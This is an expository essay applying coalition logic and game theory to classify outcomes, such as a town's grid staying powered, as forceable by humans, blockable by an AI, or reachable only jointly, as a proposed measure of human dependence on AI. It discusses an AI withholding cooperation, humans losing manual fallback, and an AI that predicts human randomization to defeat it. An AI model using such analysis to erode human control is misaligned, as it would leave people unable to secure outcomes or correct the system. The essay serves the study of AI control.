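# Which outcomes humans can force, an AI can block, or only both can reach: a classification from coalition logic

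## Forcing, blocking and reaching an outcome together

Part of game theory studies what parties can bring about or prevent, alone or with others, regardless of what they want. Logicians have built formal languages for this, including coalition logic, which can express what a group of agents can guarantee. The same tools apply when one party is human and the other is an AI system. An outcome such as "the power stays on" can be classified by whether humans can guarantee it alone, the AI can prevent it, or it requires both to act together. If people could once secure an outcome alone but now need an AI's cooperation, that outcome has changed class, so the classification might serve as a measure of human dependence on AI.

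No published work appears to state the whole classification for humans and an AI, though every operator in it is standard. The closest work, *Beyond Ability* (Wang, 2026), distinguishes four positions that a single coalition can occupy with respect to a statement and its negation. A classification for humans and an AI instead has to compare what humans can guarantee, what the AI can guarantee, and what the two could do together.

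### Game forms and coalitions

The basic object is a game form, which Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, defined as a game without utilities. A game form specifies the players, each player's strategies, and the result of every combination of strategies, but not which results the players prefer. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, recommends game forms for studying constitutions and voting procedures. They suit this purpose because the rules of a parliament stay the same when its members' preferences change.

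A strategy is a player's complete plan for the game. If each player moves only once, a strategy is a single choice. In a longer game, it is a rule that determines the player's next move, whatever has happened so far.

A coalition is any set of players, from one player to all of them, who choose their strategies jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the voting rules of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. An act proposed by the Commission needed twelve votes, so the three large states could pass it together whatever the other three did, but none of them could pass it alone. Any other act needed twelve votes from at least four states, so the three large states could not pass it by themselves. This difference in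 their power came from the game form and not from their preferences.

An outcome is a set of results. The outcome "the power stays on" includes both slow service and fast service, so either one achieves it. The modeller decides how finely to describe the results. A model of a vote can record only whether the act passed, or also who voted for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither level of description is the right one in advance.

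### The electricity game

Suppose the people of a town choose between operating their grid manually and delegating it to an AI. The AI chooses whether to run the grid or refuse. If the people operate the grid manually, the AI's choice makes no difference.

| | AI runs | AI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans operate manually** | slow service | slow service |
| **Humans delegate** | fast service | blackout |

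A party can *force* an outcome x if it has a strategy that yields x whatever the other party does. The formula [H]x means that humans can force x, [A]x means that the AI can, and [HA]x means that x is *jointly reachable*, meaning that some combination of their strategies yields x. A party can *block* x if it can force ¬x, which is every result outside x. The AI can therefore block x exactly when [A]¬x holds.

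Miller sets out power relations in a table whose rows are one coalition's strategies and whose columns are everyone else's. With the humans' strategies as rows and the AI's as columns, humans can force a set of outcomes x if every outcome in some row belongs to x. The AI can block x if no outcome in some column belongs to x. Humans and the AI can reach x together if at least one cell contains an outcome in x.

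"Power on" consists of slow service and fast service. The manual row contains only slow service, so humans can force "power on", and [H]x holds. Humans cannot force "fast service", because the manual row does not contain it and the delegation row also contains a blackout. The AI can block fast service by withholding, since that column contains only slow service and a blackout. The AI cannot force fast service either, because the humans can always stay with manual operation. Fast service is jointly reachable, since it results when the humans delegate and the AI runs.

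The blackout has the same profile. It occurs only if the human delegates and the AI withholds, so either party can rule it out. The definitions do not distinguish between welcome and unwelcome outcomes. Saying that an outcome needs both parties means only that each must make a suitable choice, not that they are cooperating.

[H]x can be true even when the AI can also force x. In this game, the AI can force "power on" too, by running the grid, which leads to slow or fast service depending on what the humans do. Humans can force any outcome that includes slow service, and any that includes both fast service and a blackout. The AI can force any outcome that includes slow service and at least one of the other two results. Game theorists call such a list, drawn up for every coalition, an *effectivity function*.

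### Strategy first, reply second

The definition of forcing contains two quantifiers, and their order carries much of the meaning. Let o(h, a) be the result when humans use strategy h and the AI uses strategy a. Then:

- [H]x means that there is an h such that, for every a, o(h, a) belongs to x.
- [A]¬x means that there is an a such that, for every h, o(h, a) lies outside x.
- [HA]x means that there are an h and an a such that o(h, a) belongs to x.

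This is the usual definition in the field, and *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) gives it for coalitions of any size. It requires a single human strategy that yields x against every AI strategy. Swapping the quantifiers gives a weaker condition, which requires only that for every AI strategy there is some human strategy that yields x. The human strategy that works may then depend on what the AI does, so humans may not know which one to use.

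*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) gives an example in which two people each own a white shirt and a blue one. If they dress at the same time, neither can guarantee that the colours match, although for any choice by the first person there is a matching choice for the second. If the second person sees the first one's shirt before dressing, the second person has four strategies: always white, always blue, the same colour as the first person, or the opposite colour. Choosing "the same colour" forces a match. The second person gains this power from the extra information, since the shirts and the possible results are the same in both versions. What humans can force against an AI therefore depends on who sees what before choosing, including whether the AI can read the town's plans before it acts.

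In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman described forcing as a contest. In each round a protagonist picks moves for everyone in the coalition, and then an antagonist picks moves for everyone else. The coalition can force the outcome if the protagonist has a strategy that wins whatever the antagonist does. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) likewise treats the members of a coalition as cooperating and everyone outside it as competing with them. Under this severe test, an AI that has run the grid faithfully for years counts the same as a saboteur if it can withhold its cooperation.

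### The four classes

Informally, the classification sorts outcomes by four conditions: humans can force the outcome, the AI can block it, only both together can reach it, or the game leaves open who prevails. As worded, these conditions overlap. Fast service meets the second and the third. A match between two people's shirts, when both dress at once, meets the third and the fourth. An outcome that no combination of choices produces trivially meets the second, because every AI strategy "blocks" it. Slightly tighter conditions remove the overlaps.

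| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-forceable | [H]x | power on |
| AI-blockable | [HA]x and [A]¬x | fast service |
| Undetermined | neither [H]x nor [A]¬x | matching shirts, if a human and an AI dress at once |
| Unreachable | not [HA]x | fast service under manual operation |

By the general laws of forcing, every outcome falls into exactly one of these classes. Outcomes that only both can reach are now a subclass of the AI-blockable outcomes rather than a separate class. An AI-blockable outcome is *both-needed* if the AI cannot force it alone either, and *AI-controlled* if the AI can.

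The electricity game has no AI-controlled outcomes, but a railway example from Alur and colleagues has both AI-controlled and both-needed ones. A train must request permission from a controller before it enters a gate. The controller can keep the train out forever by refusing, but cannot make it enter, since the train may never request permission or may give it up. Together they can get the train through. If the train stands for the humans and the controller for the AI, "the train enters" is both-needed. Once the train has made a request, "the train gets permission" is AI-controlled, because the controller can grant permission or withhold it indefinitely, whatever the train does.

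The classes are defined from the human side. Slow service, for example, is human-forceable, but from the AI's side it is an outcome that humans can block by delegating. A classification based on what the AI can force and what humans can block would put many outcomes in different classes.

### Ability, and who counts as a player

Pauly points out that effectivity captures what groups can achieve, and that predicting what will happen also requires knowing their preferences. The classification therefore does not predict outcomes. The town can force "power on" and may still end up without power, because it preferred the chance of fast service and delegated. Fast service is AI-blockable but may still arrive every day.

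The classes are also narrower than some notions of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states. A goal in that sense corresponds to an outcome in a game form, but the classes cover only achieving goals, not whether people can still decide what to aim for. The paper also excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion, whereas an outcome that is bound to happen counts as human-forceable. It argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without an AI gaining it. Fast service fits this argument because the AI can stop it but cannot produce it.

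People may be unable to carry out a strategy even if one exists. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, object that formal work on strategic ability usually allows strategies of any complexity and ignores the resources that actions use. Their logic limits the complexity of a strategy and deducts the resources each action uses from a budget that the agent cannot refill. For example, a delivery drone's route may look sound but require more energy than its battery holds. Similarly, the manual row of the electricity game belongs in the table only if the town has people who can run the grid by hand.

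Treating "humans" as one player is also an idealisation, because it assumes that everyone relevant chooses jointly. The collectives that Chin and colleagues describe have members with their own goals and may not agree on a shared one. A larger coalition can force everything its parts can force, and often more, as the three large states of the Community could. So [H]x may hold for humanity even when no government, company or household could force x alone. Similarly, several AI systems that cannot coordinate may be unable to block an outcome that a single AI with all their options could block.

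## When neither side can force or block: determinacy from 1913 onwards

An outcome is undetermined if humans cannot force it and the AI cannot block it. For example, when two people choose their shirts at the same time, neither can ensure that the shirts match or that they differ. Whether a game has undetermined outcomes depends on its rules.

An outcome x is *determined* if either [H]x or [A]¬x holds. They can't both hold, because if each party followed its strategy, the result would lie both inside x and outside it. A game form is determined if all its outcomes are. Mathematicians first studied this property in chess.

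### Chess and backward induction

In 1913 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a paper on chess that contains what most writers regard as the first theorem of game theory. The theorem is now usually stated this way: either White can force a win, or Black can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. It does not establish which of the three is true.

In *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper and found that this statement covers only a minor part of it. Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without referring to a "perfect player", and to know how many moves the winner needs. On his definition, White can force a win from a position if there is a non-empty set of continuations that all end in a White win and that includes an answer to every move Black might make. Zermelo also argued that White never needs more moves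 than there are possible positions. A longer win would repeat a position, and White could have shortened the game by playing the first time as it did the second.

The Hungarian mathematician Dénes König objected in 1927 that this argument assumes Black also behaves the same way each time the position recurs. László Kalmár repaired the proof in 1928–29 and clearly stated the theorem that, from every position, either one player can force a win or both can avoid losing.

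Textbooks often credit Zermelo with backward induction, but Schwalbe and Walker find none in the paper. The method seems to appear first in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944. It gives the simplest proof of determinacy for games in which two players move in turn, see every earlier move, face no chance events and must stop after a fixed number of moves. For humans, an AI and an outcome x, it works as follows:

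1. Mark every final position H if x has occurred there, and A if it has not.
2. Go back one move. If it is the humans' turn, mark the position H if at least one move leads to an H position, and A otherwise.
3. If it is the AI's turn, mark the position A if at least one move leads to an A position, and H otherwise.
4. Continue until the opening position has a mark.

If the opening position is marked H, humans can force x by always moving to an H position, since the AI has no move that leaves the H positions. If it is marked A, the AI can block x in the same way. Every position gets exactly one mark, so either humans can force x or the AI can block it.

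Suppose a town has delegated its grid to an AI. The AI either runs the grid or withholds service, and if it withholds service, the town can restart the grid by hand or wait. Let x be "power on at midnight". Restarting leads to an H position, so the town's position gets an H. Both of the AI's moves then lead to H positions, so humans can force x. If nobody in the town can restart the grid any more, the town can only wait. Its position then gets an A, and so does the opening position, because the AI can withhold service.

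Chess has three results, so we have to apply the argument twice, once for each player. If one player cannot force a win, the other can force at least a draw. So when neither can force a win, both can force at least a draw. In *On Zermelo's theorem*, Amir and Evstigneev (2017) prove the same three-way result for all two-player games of complete information with alternating moves and finitely many stages.

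According to *A Brief History of Determinacy* (Larson, 2010), the mathematician Stanisław Ulam noticed that determinacy in games of fixed length is essentially a fact of logic. In a game with two rounds, humans can force x if there is a first human move such that, for every AI reply, there is a second human move such that, for every second AI reply, x results. Negating this statement turns each "there is" into "for every" and the reverse. So if humans cannot force x, then for every first human move there is an AI reply such that, for every second human move, there is an AI reply that prevents x, and these replies make up a blocking strategy.

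When humans and the AI choose at the same time, the AI may be unable to block an outcome x even if humans cannot force it. For every human action, some AI action prevents x, but which one works may depend on what the humans chose, which the AI has not seen.

### Games that never end

Some outcomes, such as "the grid never fails", depend on play that never ends, so there is no last move from which to start backward induction. David Gale and Frank Stewart studied such games in 1953. Two players take turns choosing moves forever, each sees all earlier moves, and the first player wins if the resulting infinite sequence belongs to a given *payoff set*.

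Gale and Stewart proved that the game is determined if the payoff set is *open*, which means that whenever the first player wins, some finite stage of play has already settled the win. "The power eventually comes back" is open. "The grid never fails" is the opposite kind, *closed*, because any failure happens at some definite moment. *A formalization of Borel determinacy in Lean* (Manthe, 2025) describes the proof as essentially the argument for finite games. Suppose the AI cannot currently force a grid failure. Then humans always have a move that leaves the AI unable to force one, since otherwise it could have forced a failure already. For the same reason, no move by the AI can put it in a position to force one. If humans keep choosing such moves, the grid never fails, because a failure would have to occur at a moment when the AI still had no way to force one.

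Gale and Stewart also showed that some infinite games are undetermined. Their construction uses the axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, to order all the strategies of both players so that they can be handled one after another. For each strategy, they chose an infinite play that was consistent with it and had no winner yet, and awarded that play to the opponent. Such a play is always available, because each strategy allows as many plays as there are strategies in total, and every stage of the construction has used fewer than that. Every strategy therefore loses at least one play, so neither player has a winning strategy. They observed that the construction does not give any definable payoff set, and asked whether all games with suitably definable payoff sets are determined.

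Donald Martin answered much of this question in a 1975 paper, where he proved that one of the players has a winning strategy if the payoff set is Borel. The *Borel* sets are the smallest family that contains the open sets and is closed under taking complements and countable unions. For example, "the grid fails only finitely often" is Borel because it is a countable union of closed sets, one for each moment after which the grid might never fail. Any outcome built from facts about particular moments using "at some moment" and "at every moment" is Borel.

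Martin's later version of the proof relies mainly on an auxiliary game in which the players commit to parts of their strategies early. These commitments ensure that finitely many moves settle the winner, and any winning strategy in the auxiliary game can be converted into one for the original. Manthe wrote out the proof in about 5,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Before that, nobody had formalized determinacy for any class of games beyond the closed ones.

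If the parties take turns and see every earlier move, Martin's theorem rules out an unlimited horizon as a realistic source of undetermined outcomes. In models of humans and AI systems, such outcomes are much more likely to come from simultaneous or hidden choices.

### Deadlock in voting bodies

A committee can also fail to decide anything, which looks like the same problem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book introduced *simple games* for such cases, and *Simple games* (Shapley, 1962) describes them as conflicts in which each coalition is either all-powerful or ineffectual. The rules of a simple game specify which coalitions win. A coalition is *blocking* if the players outside it do not form a winning coalition. *The topology of simple games* (2025) uses this to define a dual game, whose winning coalitions are the blocking coalitions of the original.

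In the European Economic Community, for example, a proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. France and Belgium together had six, and the other four states had eleven. Neither group could pass an act without votes from the other, so both were blocking coalitions but not winning ones.

In the terms of *The Complexity of Testing Properties of Simple Games* (2008), this rule is *proper* but not *strong*. A game is proper if two coalitions with no members in common cannot both win, and strong if the players outside a losing coalition always win. *On the Complexity of the Decisive Problem* (2013) calls a game with both properties *decisive*, and reports the objection that games that are not strong invite paralysis, because a losing coalition can obstruct a decision.

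"The act passes" is still determined in a deadlock of this kind, because the other four states could block it by voting against, even though France and Belgium could not force it. If France and Belgium stand for the humans and the other four for the AI, the outcome is AI-blockable and, within that class, both-needed. This holds even if the states vote simultaneously, because a "no" vote is the best way to stop an act whatever anyone else does. In a decisive game no act is both-needed, because either the humans form a winning coalition and can pass the act, or the AI side does and can pass or block it.

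### Two channels

A real gap requires an outcome that neither side can force or block. Suppose humans send a message on channel 1 or 2 while an AI listens on one of them, and both sides choose at the same time.

| | AI listens on 1 | AI listens on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans send on 1** | message passes | message fails |
| **Humans send on 2** | message fails | message passes |

Game theorists call this pattern *matching pennies*, after the game in which two players each show a coin and one of them wins if the coins match. Every row and every column contains one success and one failure, so neither party can force or block "the message passes". Together they can reach it by agreeing on a channel beforehand. The outcome is undetermined even if both want the message to pass.

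If the AI sees the humans' channel before choosing its own, it can match or avoid that channel, so it controls whether the message passes. If the humans see the AI's channel first, they can match it and force the message to pass.

### Tight game forms

A game form without any such gap is *tight*. *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) defines tightness in several equivalent ways. Under one definition, if a set of results x includes at least one result from every column of the table, some row must lie entirely within x. That is, if the AI cannot block x, humans can force it. Pauly calls this property maximality, and coalition logic can impose it as an axiom.

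Alternating moves with full information are enough for tightness. *A three-person deterministic graphical game without Nash equilibria* (2016) restates a Zermelo-style theorem as the claim that every finite chess-like game structure has a tight game form. The electricity game is also tight, even though both parties choose at once, because the only sets humans cannot force are fast service alone, a blackout alone and the empty set, and the AI can block all three.

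This depends on how finely the table describes the results. If it records whether the AI was running during slow service, the game has four different results instead of three. Humans then cannot force the outcome "slow service with the AI running, or a blackout", because the AI may withhold when they operate manually and may run when they delegate, which gives fast service. The AI cannot block that outcome either, because running gives slow service with the AI running if humans operate manually, and withholding gives a blackout if they delegate. The finer description creates this gap without changing anyone's options. Few people would care about that outcome, so whether a game form is tight can matter less than whether the outcomes of interest are determined.

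*More on discrete convexity* (2023) explains a theorem of Shapley's that every finite table with a gap contains one of three minimal patterns, each with two rows and two columns. In each pattern, both results on one diagonal differ from both results on the other. The patterns have two, three and four different results; the channel game is the one with two. A larger table can contain such a pattern without having a gap. For example, when the second person to dress sees the first one's shirt, the columns "always white" and "always blue" still form the matching-pennies pattern, but the additional columns "same colour" and "opposite colour" close the gap. Checking a large table for gaps can be hard. Gurvich and Naumova knew of no algorithm that decides whether a table is tight (has no gap) in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the table's size.

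Tightness also affects whether a game with preferences has a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Suppose x is undetermined, humans want it and the AI wants to prevent it. If a pair of actions produces x, the AI can switch to an action that prevents it, because the humans' action does not force x. If the pair does not produce x, humans can switch to an action that does, because the AI's action does not block x. So no pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium. Gurvich proved in 1975 that a finite two-player game form has an equilibrium without randomization for every possible assignment of preferences exactly when it is tight. With three or more players, the two properties are no longer equivalent.

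An undetermined outcome may still be one that the AI can bring about by itself. In an example from Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus (2017), in *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle*, one player has two actions and the other has three:

| | AI's first action | AI's second action | AI's third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans' first action** | X | Y | Z |
| **Humans' second action** | Y | Z | X |

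Humans cannot force the outcome "X or Y", because both rows contain Z, and the AI cannot block it, because every column contains X or Y. The AI can, however, force it with its first action.

### Randomizing

So far each party has had to pick a definite strategy. In the channel game, humans do better by tossing a coin, because the message then passes with probability 1/2 whichever channel the AI listens on.

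A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability. The *value* of x, written v(x), is the highest probability of x that humans can guarantee with a mixed strategy, whatever the AI does. It makes no difference to this definition whether the AI randomizes too, because mixing its actions only averages the probabilities that the single actions would give. If the game form is finite and each party acts once, the value matches the classification:

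- x is human-forceable exactly when v(x) = 1.
- x is AI-blockable or unreachable exactly when v(x) = 0.
- x is undetermined exactly when 0 < v(x) < 1.

For the first claim, if some human action forces x, choosing it with certainty yields x with probability 1, so v(x) = 1. Conversely, suppose that v(x) = 1. Because the game is finite, humans have a mixed strategy that attains this value, yielding x with probability 1 against every AI action. Suppose the strategy plays an action h with positive probability. If h failed to yield x against some AI action, the strategy would yield x with probability below 1 against that action. So h yields x against every AI action, and humans can force x without randomizing.

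For the second claim, if the AI can block x, its blocking action keeps the probability of x at 0. This includes the case where x is unreachable, since every AI action then blocks it. Conversely, suppose that no AI action blocks x. Then for each AI action, at least one of the humans' n actions yields x. If the humans choose among all n with equal probability, they pick an action that yields x with probability at least 1/n. So v(x) is at least 1/n, which is above 0. The third claim follows from the other two.

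The AI can use the same trick. If humans cannot force x, each human action fails against at least one of the AI's m actions. By choosing uniformly, the AI keeps the probability of x to at most 1 − 1/m. For an undetermined outcome, therefore:

1/n ≤ v(x) ≤ 1 − 1/m

In the channel game n and m are both 2, so the two bounds are equal and the value is exactly 1/2. With ten channels, the value of "the message passes" falls to 1/10, while "the message fails" has value 9/10. Both outcomes are undetermined, but humans can nearly guarantee the second and have little chance of achieving the first. This difference is one reason to consider using the value as a graded index of dependence.

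The equivalence can fail if the parties have infinitely many actions. Suppose there is a channel for every whole number. Whatever probabilities the humans assign to the channels, the AI can make the chance of a match arbitrarily small by picking a sufficiently unlikely channel. The value of "the message passes" is then 0, although no single choice by the AI blocks it.

Randomizing also works only if the AI cannot learn or predict the result before it acts. An AI that sees the coin land knows which channel the humans will use, so the guaranteed probability that the message gets through drops from 1/2 to 0.

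### Repeated simultaneous choices

If humans can keep trying, a coin toss in each round may eventually succeed. de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, studied games in which two players choose simultaneously in every round and their choices determine the next state. Player 1 wants to reach a target state and player 2 wants to prevent it. Both can see the history, and both can randomize. The paper separates three degrees of success:

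- Player 1 wins *surely* if some strategy always reaches the target, against every strategy of player 2.
- Player 1 wins *almost surely* if some strategy reaches the target with probability 1 against every strategy of player 2.
- Player 1 wins *limit-surely* if, for every ε above 0, some strategy reaches the target with probability greater than 1 − ε against every strategy of player 2.

Each degree implies the next. A town that can restart its grid by hand surely reaches "power on", since one action achieves it whatever the AI does. To find all the states from which player 1 surely wins, de Alfaro and colleagues use an algorithm related to backward induction. It starts with the target states and keeps adding states in which player 1 has a move that leads into the collected set whatever player 2 does, until there are none left to add.

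The paper's example of almost-sure winning is a snowball game called left-or-right. In each round, player 1 throws at the left or right window, and player 2 stands behind one of them. This is the channel game, repeated until the two choices match. Any fixed plan of throws can fail, because player 2 might always stand behind the other window. If player 1 tosses a coin each time, the chance of no hit in the first k rounds is 1/2ᵏ, which tends to 0 as k grows. Player 1 therefore reaches the target with probability 1, after two rounds on average. An endless run of misses remains possible, so player 1 does not surely win.

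In the third example, hide-or-run, player 1 is hiding behind a small hill and wants to get home, and player 2 has a single snowball. In each round player 1 hides or runs, and player 2 waits or throws. If player 1 runs while player 2 waits, player 1 gets home. If player 1 runs as player 2 throws, the snowball hits and player 1 loses. If player 2 throws while player 1 is hiding, the snowball is gone and player 1 can go home safely. If player 1 hides and player 2 waits, the next round starts from the same position.

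Suppose player 1 runs with a small probability p in each round. If player 2 never throws, player 1 eventually runs and gets home with probability 1. If player 2 throws in some round, player 1 loses only by running in that same round, which has probability at most p. So player 1 gets home with probability at least 1 − p, and can bring this arbitrarily close to 1 by choosing a smaller p.

But no strategy guarantees that player 1 wins with probability 1. If player 1 never runs, player 2 can wait forever. If player 1 runs with positive probability in some round, player 2 can wait until the first such round and throw then. Player 1 therefore wins limit-surely but not almost surely.

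The extra safety takes more time. If player 2 keeps waiting, player 1 needs 100 rounds on average to get home with p at 1%, and 1,000 with p at 0.1%. De Alfaro and colleagues show that this is part of a general pattern. When player 1 wins surely, the number of rounds needed is at most the number of states. When player 1 wins almost surely but not surely, only the expected number of rounds has a bound. When player 1 wins only limit-surely, even the expected number has no bound.

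If the players take turns and there are no chance events, sure, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide, and every state has value 0 or 1, as one would expect from Zermelo's theorem. If the players take turns but chance events occur, almost-sure and limit-sure winning still coincide, though sure winning may be harder to achieve.

Repetition breaks part of the link between the value and the four classes. When humans and the AI play the channel game repeatedly, "a message eventually passes" has value 1, yet humans have no fixed plan that forces it, and the AI has none that blocks it. So for "eventually" outcomes, a value of 1 no longer implies that humans can force the outcome. A value of 0 still implies that the AI can block it, because *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) identifies the states of value 0 with those from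 which the opponent can surely keep play away from the target. For "never" outcomes the situation is reversed, and a value of 0 no longer implies that the AI can block the outcome. The value of "no message ever passes" is 0, because an AI that tosses a coin each round will eventually match the humans' channel with probability 1. But the AI has no fixed plan that guarantees a match, so it cannot block this outcome in the strict sense.

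## Coalition logic and the limits on what can be combined, 1982–2013

Humans either can or cannot force an outcome x, the AI either can or cannot block it, and the two either can or cannot reach it together. Only four of the eight combinations can occur, because the forcing powers in any game form satisfy a few laws that game theorists and logicians worked out between the 1980s and 2013.

### Effectivity functions

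In the bracket notation, an effectivity function lists, for each coalition C, every outcome x for which [C]x holds. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg studied these functions in a 1982 paper, and Joseph Abdou and Hans Keiding wrote a book about them in 1991. All four worked in social choice, where the players are voters who try to force or veto election results.

Complete lists are repetitive, because a coalition that can force an outcome can also force every larger one. It is enough to list the smallest outcomes. For the electricity game they are:

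| Coalition | Smallest outcomes it can force |
|---|---|
| Nobody | {slow, fast, blackout} |
| Humans | {slow}, {fast, blackout} |
| AI | {slow, fast}, {slow, blackout} |
| Both | {slow}, {fast}, {blackout} |

The first row is for the *empty coalition*, written ∅. It has no members to make choices, so [∅]x means that x results whatever anyone does.

Pauly's definition of an effectivity function requires only that a coalition able to force the outcome into one set can also force it into any set containing that one. Most writers add further conditions, but Pauly found the choice of conditions somewhat arbitrary because it varies between authors.

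### Coalition logic

Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, proposed a formal language for the powers of coalitions. The main paper, *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002), explained why describing each agent's abilities separately is not enough. If one agent can bring about state t and another can bring about state u, such a description does not specify what happens when both act at once. Coalition logic therefore attaches a game form to every state of the world, in which the players' combined actions determine the next state.

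The formulas follow a short grammar:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | [C]φ

Here p is a basic statement such as "the power is on", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and C is any coalition. The formula [C]φ is true at a state w if C can force φ to be true in the next state. In terms of effectivity functions, this means that the set of states where φ is true is on C's list at w.

Because φ may contain brackets, the language can also describe changes in what a group can force. Suppose a town has lost the staff who could run its grid by hand, so that [H]"power on" is false. If the AI could train new staff who wanted to learn, [HA][H]"power on" would be true, meaning that humans and the AI together can reach a state in which humans alone can force "power on". The formula [A]¬[H]"power on" means that the AI can bring about a state in which humans lack that ability.

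### The conditions on forcing

Pauly called an effectivity function *playable* if it meets the following conditions, where N is the coalition of all players, ⊤ is a statement that is always true, and ⊥ is one that is never true.

| Condition | In symbols | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome monotonicity | if x implies y, then [C]x implies [C]y | a strategy that yields x also yields anything that follows from x |
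| Safety | [C]⊤ | every coalition has at least one strategy |
| Liveness | ¬[C]⊥ | every combination of strategies has a result |
| Superadditivity | [C]x ∧ [D]y implies [C∪D](x ∧ y), if C and D share no members | separate coalitions can each carry out their own strategy |
| Maximality of N | ¬[∅]¬x implies [N]x | once everyone has chosen, exactly one result follows |

Superadditivity sets a minimum for what two parties can force together. In the electricity game, humans can force "fast service or a blackout" by delegating, and the AI can force "slow or fast service" by running. Fast service is the only result allowed by both, so the humans and the AI can force it together. Two parties may also be able to force more than this rule implies. In the channel game, neither side alone can force anything that isn't already certain, but together they can decide whether the message passes.

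Maximality holds because, if ¬x is not bound to happen, some combination of strategies yields x, and all the players together can choose that combination.

*Coalition monotonicity*, the rule that a larger coalition can force whatever a smaller one can, follows from the table. If C can force x, and D can force ⊤ (as safety requires), then by superadditivity C∪D can force x ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to x.

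A less obvious consequence, which Pauly states for any number of players, is that unless one party is a dictator, with complete control of the result, there is some outcome that humans and the AI can reach only together. To see why, suppose that neither party has full control, but that together they can force nothing that one of them could not force alone. Since humans lack full control, there is a possible result s that they cannot force, so the AI can force it. Likewise, there is a possible result t that the AI cannot force, so humans can. The two results differ, because the AI can force s but not t. By superadditivity, the parties could then force s and t at once, which liveness rules out.

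### From a list of powers back to a game

Every game form has a playable effectivity function. Pauly's representation theorem, which extends earlier results by Moulin and Peleg, adds the converse, that every playable effectivity function comes from some game form. If the converse holds, the table is complete, so any other general law of forcing follows from it.

The converse fails for some infinite models. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) gives a counterexample with one player, in which the possible results are the natural numbers. The player can force the result into any infinite set of numbers, but not into any finite set. The empty coalition can force the result into any set that omits only finitely many numbers. These powers meet all the conditions, but no game form produces them, because each strategy in a one-player game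 form leads to a single number, and the player could therefore force the set containing only that number.

Goranko and colleagues traced the error to a step in the original proof that fixes the strategies of a coalition's members. This step fails for the empty coalition, which has no strategies to fix. They repaired the theorem by adding the condition that whenever all players together can force x, they can force some single result in x. Effectivity functions that also meet this condition are called *truly playable*, and they are exactly the ones that come from game forms.

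With finitely many possible results, playable and truly playable functions are the same, so the correction does not affect finite models of a town and its grid. The axioms of coalition logic stay the same even for infinite models. Any formula that fails in some playable model also fails in a finite one, so the same formulas are valid in playable and truly playable models.

Two different games can also have the same effectivity function. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) describes two robots that control a warehouse gate. The senior robot can open the gate, close it or delegate the decision, and at the same moment the junior robot enters "open" or "close". When the senior robot delegates, the gate follows the junior robot's entry in one version of the game, but in the other version delegation is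 broken and the gate always closes.

Each coalition can force the same outcomes whether or not delegation works. The senior robot can force the gate open or closed, and the junior robot can force neither. If the senior robot stands for humans and the junior one for an AI, "the gate is open" is human-forceable in both cases, so the classification does not show whether humans can hand the decision over. To capture the difference, Chen and colleagues use *actual powers*, which record exactly which results each action leaves possible. The senior robot can leave both results possible by delegating, but only in the version where delegation works.

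### Four combinations out of eight

The playability conditions settle which combinations of [H]x, [A]¬x and [HA]x can occur when humans and the AI are the only players.

1. [H]x and [A]¬x cannot both be true. By superadditivity, humans and the AI could then force x ∧ ¬x together, which liveness forbids.
2. If [H]x is true, so is [HA]x, by coalition monotonicity.
3. If [HA]x is false, [A]¬x is true. By maximality, when the two together cannot force x, ¬x results whatever anyone does, so [∅]¬x holds. By coalition monotonicity, [A]¬x holds too.

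| [H]x | [A]¬x | [HA]x | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | human-forceable |
| no | yes | yes | AI-blockable |
| no | yes | no | unreachable |
| no | no | yes | undetermined |
| yes | yes | yes | impossible, by 1 |
| yes | yes | no | impossible, by 1 and 2 |
| yes | no | no | impossible, by 2 and 3 |
| no | no | no | impossible, by 3 |

Each remaining class has an example in the electricity game or the case of the two people choosing shirts, so no general law could rule out another row.

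By step 3, the AI can block any outcome that is not jointly reachable. Humans and the AI can therefore always bring about an undetermined outcome by coordinating, as they can in the channel game.

The table also shows that once we know whether humans can force x and whether the AI can block it, we need the third fact, [HA]x, only to distinguish AI-blockable outcomes from unreachable ones.

### Eventually and always

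Coalition logic describes what a coalition can force in one step. The alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) of Alur and colleagues can express that a coalition has a strategy to make p true at the next step, to keep p true always, or to keep p true until q becomes true. "Eventually q" is the special case of "until q" in which nothing is required in the meantime. [H]"eventually p" means that humans have a strategy that makes p true at some point, whatever the AI does.

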